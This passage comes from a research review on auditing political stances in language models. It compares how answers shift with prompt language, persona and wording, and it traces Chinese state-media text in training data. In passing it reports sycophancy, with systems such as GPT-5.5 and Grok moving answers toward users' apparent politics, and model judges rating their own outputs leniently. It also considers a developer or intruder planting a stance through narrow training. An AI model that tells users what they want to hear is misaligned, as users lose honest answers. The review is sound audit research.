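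The models largely shared this pattern. The researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its scores by language and topic from the average of the other ten. The predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for sampling noise. Chinese, American, French, Canadian and South Korean developers are unlikely to have produced the same pattern by separately imposing stances. The more likely cause is something the models share, such as overlapping web text or similar post-training. If the models had learned the opinions of each language's speakers from web text, the neutral points should resemble the results of opinion surveys. The researchers compared the neutral points with the World Values Survey on 11 topics and found no significant correlation, though 16 languages are too few to rule out a correlation.

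Translation quirks could also explain the differences between languages. All eleven models received the same prompts, translated by Claude Opus 4.7, so an odd phrase in Thai would have pushed every model the same way. To judge how much wording matters, the researchers measured the effect of swapping near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding", within one language. A swap moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. They conclude that a different translation would have to matter substantially more than a synonym swap to explain the language effect.

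This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a new translation would change several phrases at once. If three phrases each produced an independent shift of 0.163, the combined shift would typically be about 0.28 (0.163 × √3), as large as the effect of language. The translation check is somewhat reassuring, since it flagged none of the topic names and most of the phrases it did flag were the small words that set the side. But according to the check, 29 of the 225 translations of those words may have the wrong polarity, which could blur or reverse the axis. Settling the question would require a second, independent translation.

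The topics limit the conclusion further. A government or a developer has little reason to impose a stance on public transport, and the 14 topics include no territorial dispute, named leader or massacre. The tiny share for M shows that these models differ little in where they place neutral text on general subjects, but it gives almost no information about the subjects on which someone would want to tamper. Ten passages are also too few to judge one model on one topic in one language, because results from another ten prompts for each such combination would have correlated with the first set at only about 0.4.

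### Errors by model judges

In a second test, the same study used Gemini 3 Flash to compare a model's responses to requests for each side of an issue and judge whether it had helped both equally. The judge marked 14.5% of 12,318 pairs as uneven. In those pairs, the supporting side got better help about eleven times as often as the opposing side, and the problem was worst on gender, immigration and climate change. Results differed greatly between models. Gemini 3 Flash treated both sides alike in 99.6% of its pairs, while Aya Expanse, from the Canadian company Cohere, did so in 69.2%. The finding that language matters more than the model therefore holds for the neutral point but may not hold for other measures of stance.

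Gemini's near-perfect score came from Gemini, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. Before choosing a judge, the researchers had therefore given about 2,400 pairs to three candidates:

- Cohere's Command A rated its own responses 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did. It also seems to have read the scale for refusals backwards, since its scores correlated negatively with both of theirs.
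- OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear favouritism towards itself, but it rated 97.2% of the pairs as even, where Gemini rated 85.9%.
- Gemini rated its own responses very slightly lower than the others did.

The researchers read 12 of the 258 pairs that Gemini flagged as imbalanced and GPT-5.4-mini did not, and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some, the model being tested had listed the arguments it was asked for and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4-mini apparently counted any substantial text as help. All three judges agreed on which topics had the largest imbalance and on its direction, so those findings are more reliable than the 14.5% figure.

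A judge that scores answers too generously by the same amount in every language does little harm to a comparison, because the error cancels when one language's score is subtracted from another's. The comparison is distorted when the judge is too generous in one language and too strict in another. Lim and Röttger's judge was about equally accurate in English (0.81) and Chinese (0.80). This is a useful check, but the errors could still lean towards praise in one language and criticism in the other. Auditors should compare the direction of the errors as well as their number.

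### American and Chinese issues

Lim and Röttger chose subjects on which governments do have a position. They grouped about 13,400 news articles by subject and picked 60 issues, 30 about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. Examples include the treatment of Uyghurs and American policy on Taiwan. They framed each issue in three ways and put each framing into 100 realistic writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel, in both languages. They gave the resulting 36,000 prompts to each of four models, two American and two Chinese.

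Between 43% and 67% of the texts were neutral. The table leaves those out and gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, calculated from the published results.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
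| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On Chinese issues, every model was more favourable in Chinese. DeepSeek's score rose by 41 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 36, so an auditor who tested only DeepSeek could easily have blamed Chinese censorship for a gap that an American model nearly matches. The Chinese models still scored higher on average than the American ones, by about 9 points in English and about 24 in Chinese. In the sum, most of the gap belongs to L, and a smaller part, specific to the Chinese models, belongs to D. Lim and Röttger could not tell which of the possible causes produced that smaller part, and they make no causal claim.

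An auditor needs a second set of subjects, here the American issues, to separate a model's stance on an issue from its general tone in a language. GPT-4o-mini and Llama were also more favourable towards the American issues in Chinese, so some of their increase on Chinese issues may come from a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese. The two Chinese models became more critical of the American issues in Chinese, which such a tendency cannot explain.

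These scores measure the stance on an issue as worded, which is not always a stance on a country. For example, the American list includes stronger cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text that welcomed it would count as favourable. The translations may also affect the scores. GPT-4o-mini, Llama and DeepSeek differed most between languages on "Chinese foreign influence campaigns". In English the phrase suggests covert manipulation, but the Chinese version is closer to "China's outward influence movement". The Chinese phrase for Xi Jinping's "approach to governance" sounds classical, something like "the art of governing a country". Lim and Röttger translated the issues carefully by hand, but a faithful translation can still have different connotations.

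To compare the two influences, they calculated how much the mix of labels changed when they switched the language and when they switched from American to Chinese models. On a scale where 0 means identical mixes, the average change was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for the developer's country. The effect of language was less than a fifth larger, whereas in *Clash of Languages* it was five times as large. The two studies use different measures, so these ratios are not strictly comparable, but much of the contrast is probably due to the choice of subjects, since models from different countries write similarly about schools and buses but much less so about Tibet.

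### Political leaders and dissidents

In a 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" that didn't ask for opinions or arguments. They prompted each model in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also tagged the figures with political positions, using 61 tags in all, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

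The combinations of model and language differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 55% of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish tended towards the pluralist end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the nationalist end. The researchers then compared Chinese companies' models answering in Chinese with American companies' models answering in English. The figures whom the American group rated more favourably were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those whom the Chinese group rated more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because this comparison changes both the language and the developer, it cannot show how much each contributed.

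Buyl and colleagues' comparisons within one language are more informative, because the language of the prompt cannot explain the differences between models. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures associated with disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those associated with central planning. The developers' design choices are a more likely cause, but Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes.

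The rating step is the weak point because each model rated its own descriptions. A change of language could therefore have altered the description, the rating or both. If a model treats a hostile account of a dissident as plain fact, it may rate the account "neutral", and its stance would not show in the results. Having one outside judge rate all the descriptions would reveal this, but would add that judge's own errors. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes De Bie, one of the researchers, as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", though widespread use could make them matter.

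In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied models' attitudes to current world leaders in English and Mandarin. Their main test is closer to the questionnaires in the previous section. Eight models answered 39 survey questions about the leader of each of 197 countries on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). Leaders of authoritarian states averaged −0.07 in English and +0.10 in Mandarin across the eight models, and every model rated them more favourably in Mandarin.

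Scores for leaders of democracies also rose, from +0.11 to +0.21, so about three fifths of the increase for authoritarian leaders matches a general increase for all leaders and does not suggest particular sympathy for autocrats. Similarly, the American models in Lim and Röttger's test wrote more favourably in Chinese about both countries' issues. The rest of the increase narrowed the difference between the two groups of leaders. This difference narrowed in six models but grew slightly in Gemini and Grok.

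The same researchers also used open questions, asking each model to name role models for 222 nationalities. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each person was a political figure and, if so, whether the person was aligned with democratic or authoritarian values. Authoritarian figures, such as Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad, made up 14% of all the names in English and 19% in Mandarin. Three other models classified a tenth of the names and largely agreed with Gemini. The result is hard to interpret as a stance because models often seem to take "role model" to mean someone historically important, and the important politicians in a country that has had mostly autocratic rulers will mostly be autocrats. When the researchers defined the term so that it clearly implied approval, models named fewer authoritarian figures but still included some.

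### One document in Russian and Ukrainian

Large studies reduce each answer to a number, which makes it hard to picture how a language gap looks to a reader. *The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) compares two conversations closely. In May 2019, a group of Ukrainian civil society organisations published a list of "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English version and asked it, once in Russian and once in Ukrainian, to translate the statement, analyse its political meaning and describe the signatories.

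Both analyses included the same facts, including the president's 73% of the vote and the absence of trade unions among the signatories. The Russian one described the signatories as a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", while the Ukrainian one described a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" acting as "watchdogs". Both were accurate on those facts, but they would give a reader opposite impressions of whether the organisations had acted legitimately.

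Smirnov considers training text the most plausible cause, because Russian state media and their allies produce much of the Russian-language writing on Ukrainian civil society. But the evidence is very thin, consisting of one conversation per language about one document, and Smirnov acknowledges that repeating the prompts could have produced different wording. The conversations also differed before the analysis began, because ChatGPT had already translated the statement and may have followed the tone of its own translation. According to PulseAugur's *LLM analysis of political documents shifts with prompt language*, a later version of the study adds Claude Opus and finds a difference in the same direction but of a different strength. The case illustrates a possible effect for larger studies to test.

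### Defect or local relevance

Researchers disagree about whether such differences are faults. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, calls them a security problem for Europe. Samokhodskyi's organisation, Policy Genome, asked six chatbots seven questions about Russia's war against Ukraine. One question was whether the Bucha massacre was staged (Euronews, 2026). The case for calling differences between languages a defect is very strong on a question like that, because the massacre happened regardless of the language in which the question is asked.

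Most of the studies in this section concern judgements, where the matter is less clear. Smirnov suggests that ChatGPT may have been adapting appropriately to the conventions of two communities of readers, and leaves open whether it should. Buyl and colleagues go further and argue that neutrality is a cultural idea, so there is no fixed standard for measuring bias. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that a healthy democracy needs competing viewpoints more than neutral ones. On this view, regulators should prevent monopolies and require openness about design choices, and might encourage countries to build models that reflect local views.

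That argument applies better to differences between models than to differences within one model. Someone who buys two newspapers knows that they have different editors, but someone who asks ChatGPT a question in Russian has no reason to expect a different outlook from the one an English speaker would get, and may have no way to check. Language also doesn't reliably show what people think or where they live. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, and Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries with very different governments.

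A model may reasonably discuss different institutions when it writes about public transport in Portuguese and in Chinese. *Clash of Languages* addresses the defence that such differences are locally relevant by comparing each neutral passage only with the model's own arguments in the same language. Local content should then affect all the passages alike, so a remaining shift between languages would be an inconsistency. This reply is only partly convincing, because if buses are unreliable in the places associated with a language, a fair summary in that language may well be closer to the critics' case than one in another language.

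A model could sensibly be allowed to vary its examples, emphasis and citations of local law between languages, while a change in documented facts would count as an error. Judgements about who is legitimate or to blame fall in between, and for these the model could at least tell the user that the matter is disputed. These distinctions do not depend on how the difference arose. Unbalanced web text alone may cause a harmful gap, and a developer who had deliberately imposed a stance in one language could defend it as local relevance.

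## Changing the persona and the wording

An auditor can also keep the language fixed and change only the persona (a persona comparison) or only the wording (a wording comparison). To change the wording, the auditor paraphrases the question, reverses it ("Was Russia unjustified...?" instead of "Was Russia justified...?") or reframes it, for example by putting an argument in front of it.

Changing the persona and the wording within English can help explain why a model's answers differ between languages. If a model answers differently in Chinese because it infers that the user lives in China, telling it in English that the user lives in China should have a similar effect. If several English wordings of one question produce answers as far apart as the English and Chinese versions do, the difference may come from the wording rather than the language.

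### Political roles in 14 languages

*Navigating the digital spectrum* varied language, persona and wording together. The researchers gave the 62 Political Compass statements to four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model answered without a persona and in five political roles: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left, authoritarian right and centrist. For each model in each role, the researchers drew 300 prompts from up to 134,400 combinations of language, instructions, answer symbols, option order and persona wording. They read each answer's probability directly from the model, so chance variation between repeated answers did not affect the results.

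Changing the persona moved the scores much more than changing the language did. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, +6.94 with a free-market persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one. Changing the language shifted scores by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points and rarely changed the order of the personas. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could shift a score as much as French or German, so the amount of training text in a language does not explain the shifts in any simple way.

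The researchers conclude that the models probably apply the same political map in every language, and that translation and differences in word probabilities between languages shift the scores. They therefore treat language as a major factor in measurement, not as proof that a model reasons within another political culture. The results fit this conclusion, but the study varied only the language and never the user's country, so it could not test the cultural explanation directly. The comparison with personas may also understate how much language matters to an auditor, since a stance imposed on a single issue might shift the total score no more than a change of language does.

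One role, the authoritarian left, hardly worked. Excluding the smallest model, which answered almost at random, the models playing this role gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic statements but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones, where chance would give 50%. They almost never refused. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. American and Chinese models both behaved this way, so a rule at one company is unlikely to be the cause. The training text, safety training or the way the test defines authoritarianism could each be responsible.

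### System prompts and the user's identity

A persona can belong to the model or to the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between the user's political label, the user's stated opinion and a role that the system prompt assigns to the model. The first two can reveal *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that argues like a conservative after being told to be one is following instructions, which isn't sycophancy.

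Telling a model to adopt a persona can greatly change its answers. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, had seven commercial models respond to 70 statements without a persona and under 12 political personas, ten times each. The persona explained about 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the axis from progress to tradition, while the choice of model explained less than 3% on either axis.

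These percentages depend heavily on the study design. Bućan and colleagues chose personas that spanned the political spectrum, and they acknowledge that this partly guarantees the large share. A study they cite, by Sakhawat and colleagues, kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, and there the model accounted for over 90% of the variance. A share of variance measures how much one factor mattered relative to the other things the researchers chose to vary, and the same caution applies to the 62% for language in *Clash of Languages*.

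A model's starting point can also mislead an auditor who compares personas. On scales from 0 to 100, the strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models by 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them by 38. This gap doesn't show that the models are easier to push to the right, because most of them started on the left and had further to move in that direction. The left-wing persona still brought them closer to its end of the scale than the right-wing persona did.

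Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, found much weaker effects from system prompts. They asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom under left-wing and right-wing prompts and measured the difference in their answers. Neither a short label nor a list of nine policy positions in the system prompt changed most models' answers much. When they put four example questions with left-wing or right-wing answers into the user's message, the models' answers shifted substantially, mostly on economic questions. The shift grew as they raised the number of examples from one to nine.

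Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the models in the early experiments had eight billion parameters or fewer, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that a detailed persona description worked better than a short label only in larger models. Size can't explain all of it, because GPT-4.1's answers also shifted little, while those of the tiny Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shifted a great deal. The persona's position in the prompt can also matter. In *Position is Power* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku described heterosexual people in secular terms when the user's message said "I am a Christian", but brought in Christian beliefs when the same fact was in the system prompt. An auditor who tries one persona in one position and sees no change therefore hasn't shown that the stance is fixed.

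*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found GPT-4o highly sensitive to a user's stated political label, but real users seldom announce one. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used five types of scripted user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, who revealed their views through small talk. Each user then asked a question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The experiment comprised 7,500 conversations with six systems. Two model judges scored the abortion answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and counted an answer that listed both sides without choosing one as a refusal.

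| System | Abortion answers refused | Shift towards the user's side per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | no answers to score |

GPT-5.5's average answer ranged from 4.82 for strongly conservative users to 8.40 for strongly liberal ones. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in only 3% to everyone else. If an auditor had scored every refusal as a 5, all the systems except GPT-5.5 would have looked close to neutral. The shifts for the systems that mostly refused are based on few answers, only 65 for Claude. When Timoneda gave refusals the scores that would most weaken the result, only GPT-5.5's shift on abortion remained.

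The experiment also included a harmless question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, on which all six systems moved towards the user's opinion. So they can adapt, but something about abortion restrains most of them. Timoneda calls such behaviour a policy, but uses the word for habits that emerge in training as well as for rules that a developer wrote. The most suggestive case is Grok, which gave conservative users the answers they favoured and liberal users centrist ones, in line with the stated political aims of its developer, xAI. The older Grok 3 had accommodated liberal users too, and the change between versions did not show in the average position.

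### Paraphrases, reversals and arguments

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They paraphrased each question three ways and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then reversed the question, added an argument against the model's stance, added arguments for both sides, or translated the question into the languages of the countries concerned. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 pairs of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral 7B on 19. Even before these changes to the question, Mistral gave opposite answers to different paraphrases of the same question on 11 issues.

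Seven of the models went through every test. By the published counts, translation changed 24% of their stances where the researchers applied it, an opposing argument changed 16%, and a reversal changed 9%. The 24% figure somewhat overstates the effect of language, because on disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean islands, the researchers tested the models in both countries' languages and counted a change in either.

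Reversing a question exposes a model's habit of agreeing. Suppose a model answers yes to "Is the policy justified?" 80% of the time, but also to "Is the policy unjustified?" 60% of the time. It supports the policy in 80% of its answers to the first question and 40% of its answers to the second, an average of 60%. An auditor who asked only the first question would overestimate its support. The reversed question has to be a true opposite, though. Alali and colleagues paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis, and a model can answer yes to both without contradiction.

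When Bianchi and colleagues reversed their 200 questions, most models, except the Gemma and GPT-5 models, now shifted in the opposite political direction to the one the examples implied. The researchers suspect that the models had seen similar tests in training, or were more guarded when a question asked directly about liberal views. A simpler possibility is that the examples had made the models more or less likely to say yes to any question, which would look like a shift to one side on the original questions and to the other side on the reversed ones.

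Parts of a prompt with no political content can also produce a score. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a model that always chose the first option would have scored +4.36 on the authoritarian side, so the researchers varied the order of the options and the answer symbols. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared how models and people divided politically over policy proposals. Labeling the ends of a numbers-only scale with words raised the correlation between the models' divisions and people's from 0.49 to 0.83 for France and from 0.41 to 0.77 for Brazil.

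In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues made answers more stable by including people's survey responses in the prompt as examples. Examples also changed the answers most in *Political Plasticity*, so an auditor who uses this method should check that the examples do not also supply the stance.

### How many paraphrases are enough

The noise term in the first section's sum meant variation between repeated tries of the same prompt. Repeating a prompt does not average out the effect of its wording, so an auditor who uses only one wording will mistake that effect for another term in the sum. The auditor has to test several wordings and repeat each one.

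The following illustration borrows its figures from *Navigating the digital spectrum*. An auditor wants to know whether a model's compass score differs between English and Chinese. Let *d* be the true difference and *s* the standard deviation of the score from one wording to another. With *n* separate wordings in each language, the standard error of the measured difference is *s*√(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs *d* to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives:

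*n* ≈ 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)²

The smallest spread the study reports for its larger Gemma models is about 0.49 points, in the Marxist role. A spread of 1.0 is an assumption for a less steady model.

| True difference between languages | Wordings per language if *s* = 0.49 | Wordings per language if *s* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 points | 16 | 63 |
| 0.65 points | 9 | 38 |
| 0.80 points | 6 | 25 |

A single wording would be enough to reveal a persona that moves the score by nine points. The 11 paraphrases per statement in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* would be enough to detect a typical language gap of 0.65 points at the smaller spread, but not at the larger one. If the auditor compares each paraphrase with its translation, and wording effects have a correlation of 0.5 across languages, the number needed falls by about half. Repeating one wording does not help, because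 the standard error stays at about 1.4 points when the spread is 1.0.

An audit of one issue often has only yes-or-no answers, which contain less information. Detecting a rise in agreement from 60% to 80% takes about 79 wordings in each language. Three wordings per language are too few to establish even a complete reversal. If three of the six answers favour each side, chance alone would separate them perfectly by language one time in ten. With four wordings per language, that probability falls to one in 35. The individual changes that Alali and colleagues recorded, with three paraphrases per test, are therefore much less reliable than their totals.

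### Does a stable answer show conviction?

Alali and colleagues report that Lunardi, La Barbera and Roitero argued in 2024 that a model may not understand political concepts if its answers change with the wording, while consistent answers may indicate a genuine leaning. An auditor might then treat stable stances as firmly held and disregard the others.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the smallest Gemma model gave left-leaning answers to half of the economic statements, the rate expected from guessing, while the largest did so for 71%. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models took consistent sides on policy surveys but were inconsistent on real bills and court cases, where it is seldom clear from the text which side is conservative. On the court cases, the typical model sided with each party's usual position about equally often. *MillStone* (2025) reports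 that Moore and colleagues also found large models consistent across paraphrases and languages.

But a model can understand a question and still change its answer. If it finds two answers almost equally likely, a change in wording can switch its choice, just as a change in language can. When Alali and colleagues asked models directly about Kashmir, only OpenAI's o3-mini stayed neutral, and it stopped being neutral under all four of their methods. When they put a short counterargument before the question, GPT-5 stopped saying that demands for democracy had primarily driven the Arab Spring. That could reflect a weak grasp of the subject, deference to the user or a reasonable response to an argument about a complicated event.

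Stability is no better as a sign of conviction. All nine models consistently answered that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified, more likely because their training text was one-sided than because every developer had trained its model on that question. A model can also be stable because it has a stock answer. When asked whether China was violating human rights in Xinjiang, DeepSeek called the allegations unfounded and politically motivated, and it gave nearly the same reply when the question began with a claim about more than a million detainees. A reply that depends only on the subject will stay the same however the question is worded. Gemma 4's refusals on abortion were perfectly stable but favoured neither side.

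Sampling settings can make a model's answers look firmer than they are. A temperature of zero hides the variation between tries, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that it also made models more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

An imposed stance may be unstable too. A developer or intruder who trained a model on many phrasings in many languages would probably produce a stable stance, but one who used a few English examples might produce a stance that appears only in answers to similar English questions. An audit that disregarded every unstable answer would miss a stance of the second kind.

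### Four patterns and their possible causes

Persona and wording tests together can produce four broad patterns, each of which can be explained with or without an imposed stance.

| Pattern | Possible cause without an imposed stance | Possible cause with one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable everywhere | One-sided text, a settled fact or a stock answer | Training on the position in many wordings and languages |
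| Changes with the user's apparent identity | Training that rewards agreement with users | A rule to answer some users differently |
| Changes only with wording | A near-even view, weak understanding or a habit of saying yes | Training on a few phrasings, or a filter that reacts to certain words |
| Stable except on a short list of topics | Conflicting text about those topics in different languages | Rules for those topics that work only in some languages or wordings |

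The direction of the change helps explain the second pattern. Raters who prefer agreeable answers should push a model to accommodate liberal and conservative users alike, so if a model accommodates only one side, as Grok does, that needs a further explanation. A model can also guess who the user is from the language of the question. Timoneda cites a finding by Urman and Makhortykh that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. To learn whether the cause was the language itself or a guess about the user, an auditor could ask in Russian as someone living in Canada and in English as someone living in Moscow. *Navigating the digital spectrum* recommends crossing language and country in this way.

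If an answer changes only with the wording, the auditor should look at which words change it. Changes with no clear pattern suggest noise. If the stance appears whenever a prompt contains a particular name and disappears when a description replaces the name, a narrow rule tied to that name becomes more plausible.

An auditor who tests 100 topics at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms, so a short list of unstable topics can arise by chance. The list is stronger evidence if it reappears with new paraphrases and other models do not share it. Territorial disputes are poor evidence because many models may be unstable on them. On issues between countries with different languages, Alali and colleagues found that the models' stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases, as one would expect if each country's texts favour its own claim.

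A model can also show the opposite pattern, varying on many topics but staying fixed on a few. In the same study, DeepSeek changed its stance on eight of the 19 issues that did not concern China's own conduct, but on only one of the five that did. The exception was Xinjiang, where two of the four methods moved it from its pro-government position. This pattern does not show that DeepSeek has a list of protected topics, because other models were similarly fixed on the same five issues. GPT-5 changed its stance on only one of them, and Grok-3-mini on none. DeepSeek differed only in the side it took, since both of the other models opposed the Chinese government on all five issues when asked directly.

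## Tracing language gaps to training text

Ideally, an auditor would test whether training text caused a language gap by training a large model twice, with and without the suspect text, and comparing the answers. Few people outside the AI companies could afford this, and the companies rarely disclose their training data. Waight and colleagues therefore ran six smaller studies for their state media paper, which *Nature* published in May 2026. The paper makes the strongest case so far that text alone can make a model more favourable to a government in one language than in another. They concede that each study alone has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains the six together.

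### State media in a public training set

The researchers first searched for Chinese state media in the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. They already had two sets of "state-coordinated media," their term for text that the government scripted or selected. One contained about 531,000 articles from party and commercial newspapers that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

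To find copies, they cut each document into overlapping runs of five words and measured how many runs it shared with an article. When no run occurs twice in the same text, the measure, called cosine similarity, is:

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in the document × runs in the article)

The researchers counted a document and an article as a match if they scored at least 0.2. For example, a pair with 100 runs each would score 0.2 if they shared 20. Two assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

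*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that about 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection, contain wording that also appears in state-coordinated media. The rate was about the same for documents that mention soccer or the weather, but it ranged from 3% to 24% for those that mention political leaders and institutions. It was highest for documents that mention plenums, the full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

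A developer could not remove this text just by blocking official websites, because only about 12% of the matching documents came from known Chinese government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most matches were partial, often a passage on a page with unrelated material. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese web explains more of the matches than direct reprints do.

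Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's summary for general readers, says that state-produced news is 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia in the CulturaX training set. That ratio favors the team's argument because it compares state media wording found anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. The makers of CulturaX also removed duplicates, which may have deleted Wikipedia pages that other sites had copied. When the researchers searched for the wording of Wikipedia articles the same way they had searched for state media, the ratio fell to about 12.

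### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

CulturaX shows what text is available to a developer, but OpenAI or Anthropic could have filtered it. The second study tested indirectly whether they had. Language models memorise a small part of their training text, especially passages that occur often. Waight and colleagues used a statistical method to pick 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the continuation into the real ending.

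Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a share as for the general phrases. Obvious endings do not explain this result. A model might complete a phrase that was not in its training data if the ending were obvious, but the researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the general ones. Some of the general phrases were boilerplate, such as a website's disclaimer that an article represents only its author's views.

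The models had therefore probably trained on this wording, whether from an official site or a copy. The percentages do not measure how much of it the models trained on, because the researchers deliberately chose common and distinctive phrases. They also do not measure whether the wording changed any model's political answers.

*Memorization Evidence*, one of the paper's companion pages, repeats the test on ten newer models and reports higher rates for newer and larger ones. Part of that rise may come from changes to the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens (fragments of text), compared with 64 for the older models. The scoring now also accepts the right ending anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match. Comparing state and general phrases within one model is safer, since both kinds went through the same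 procedure.

### Training a model on state media

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained one themselves. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They gave copies of it further training on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles;
- other news from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted articles in topic, year and length;
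- general web text from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

Every copy, including one with no extra Chinese text, was then trained on the same roughly 6,700 example instructions and answers, mostly in English, so that it could respond to questions. GPT-4o compared the copies' Chinese answers to 144 questions about China. If the extra text had made no difference, each copy would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted examples, the model's answer was more favourable in almost 80% of comparisons. Those examples totalled at most about 3.3 million tokens, since each was limited to 512.

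All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. The table shows the copies' answers when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. Each trained copy had seen 64,000 examples.

| Extra training text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, a state led by the Communist Party |
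| Other state-controlled news | No, a "hybrid" system |
| Scripted news | No, a democracy |

A win rate measures how often one answer is more favourable than another, but not by how much, so a model could win every comparison by adding one polite adjective to each answer. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. But single examples can mislead. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the copy trained on general web text called them free and described the system as multi-party, which was about as favourable as anything written by the copy trained on scripted news.

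The comparison with general web text exaggerates the effect of scripting. The researchers matched that text to the scripted articles by length but not by topic, and the sites that supply the most Chinese pages to CulturaX include an IT news service and a hairstyling business. Training on fewer political documents will probably change a model's political answers less, whatever the documents' slant. The other state-controlled news is a fairer comparison, although the researchers matched its topics only in broad groups such as business and finance. This comparison suggests that scripted articles have a greater effect than ordinary Chinese news.

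#### Spillover between languages

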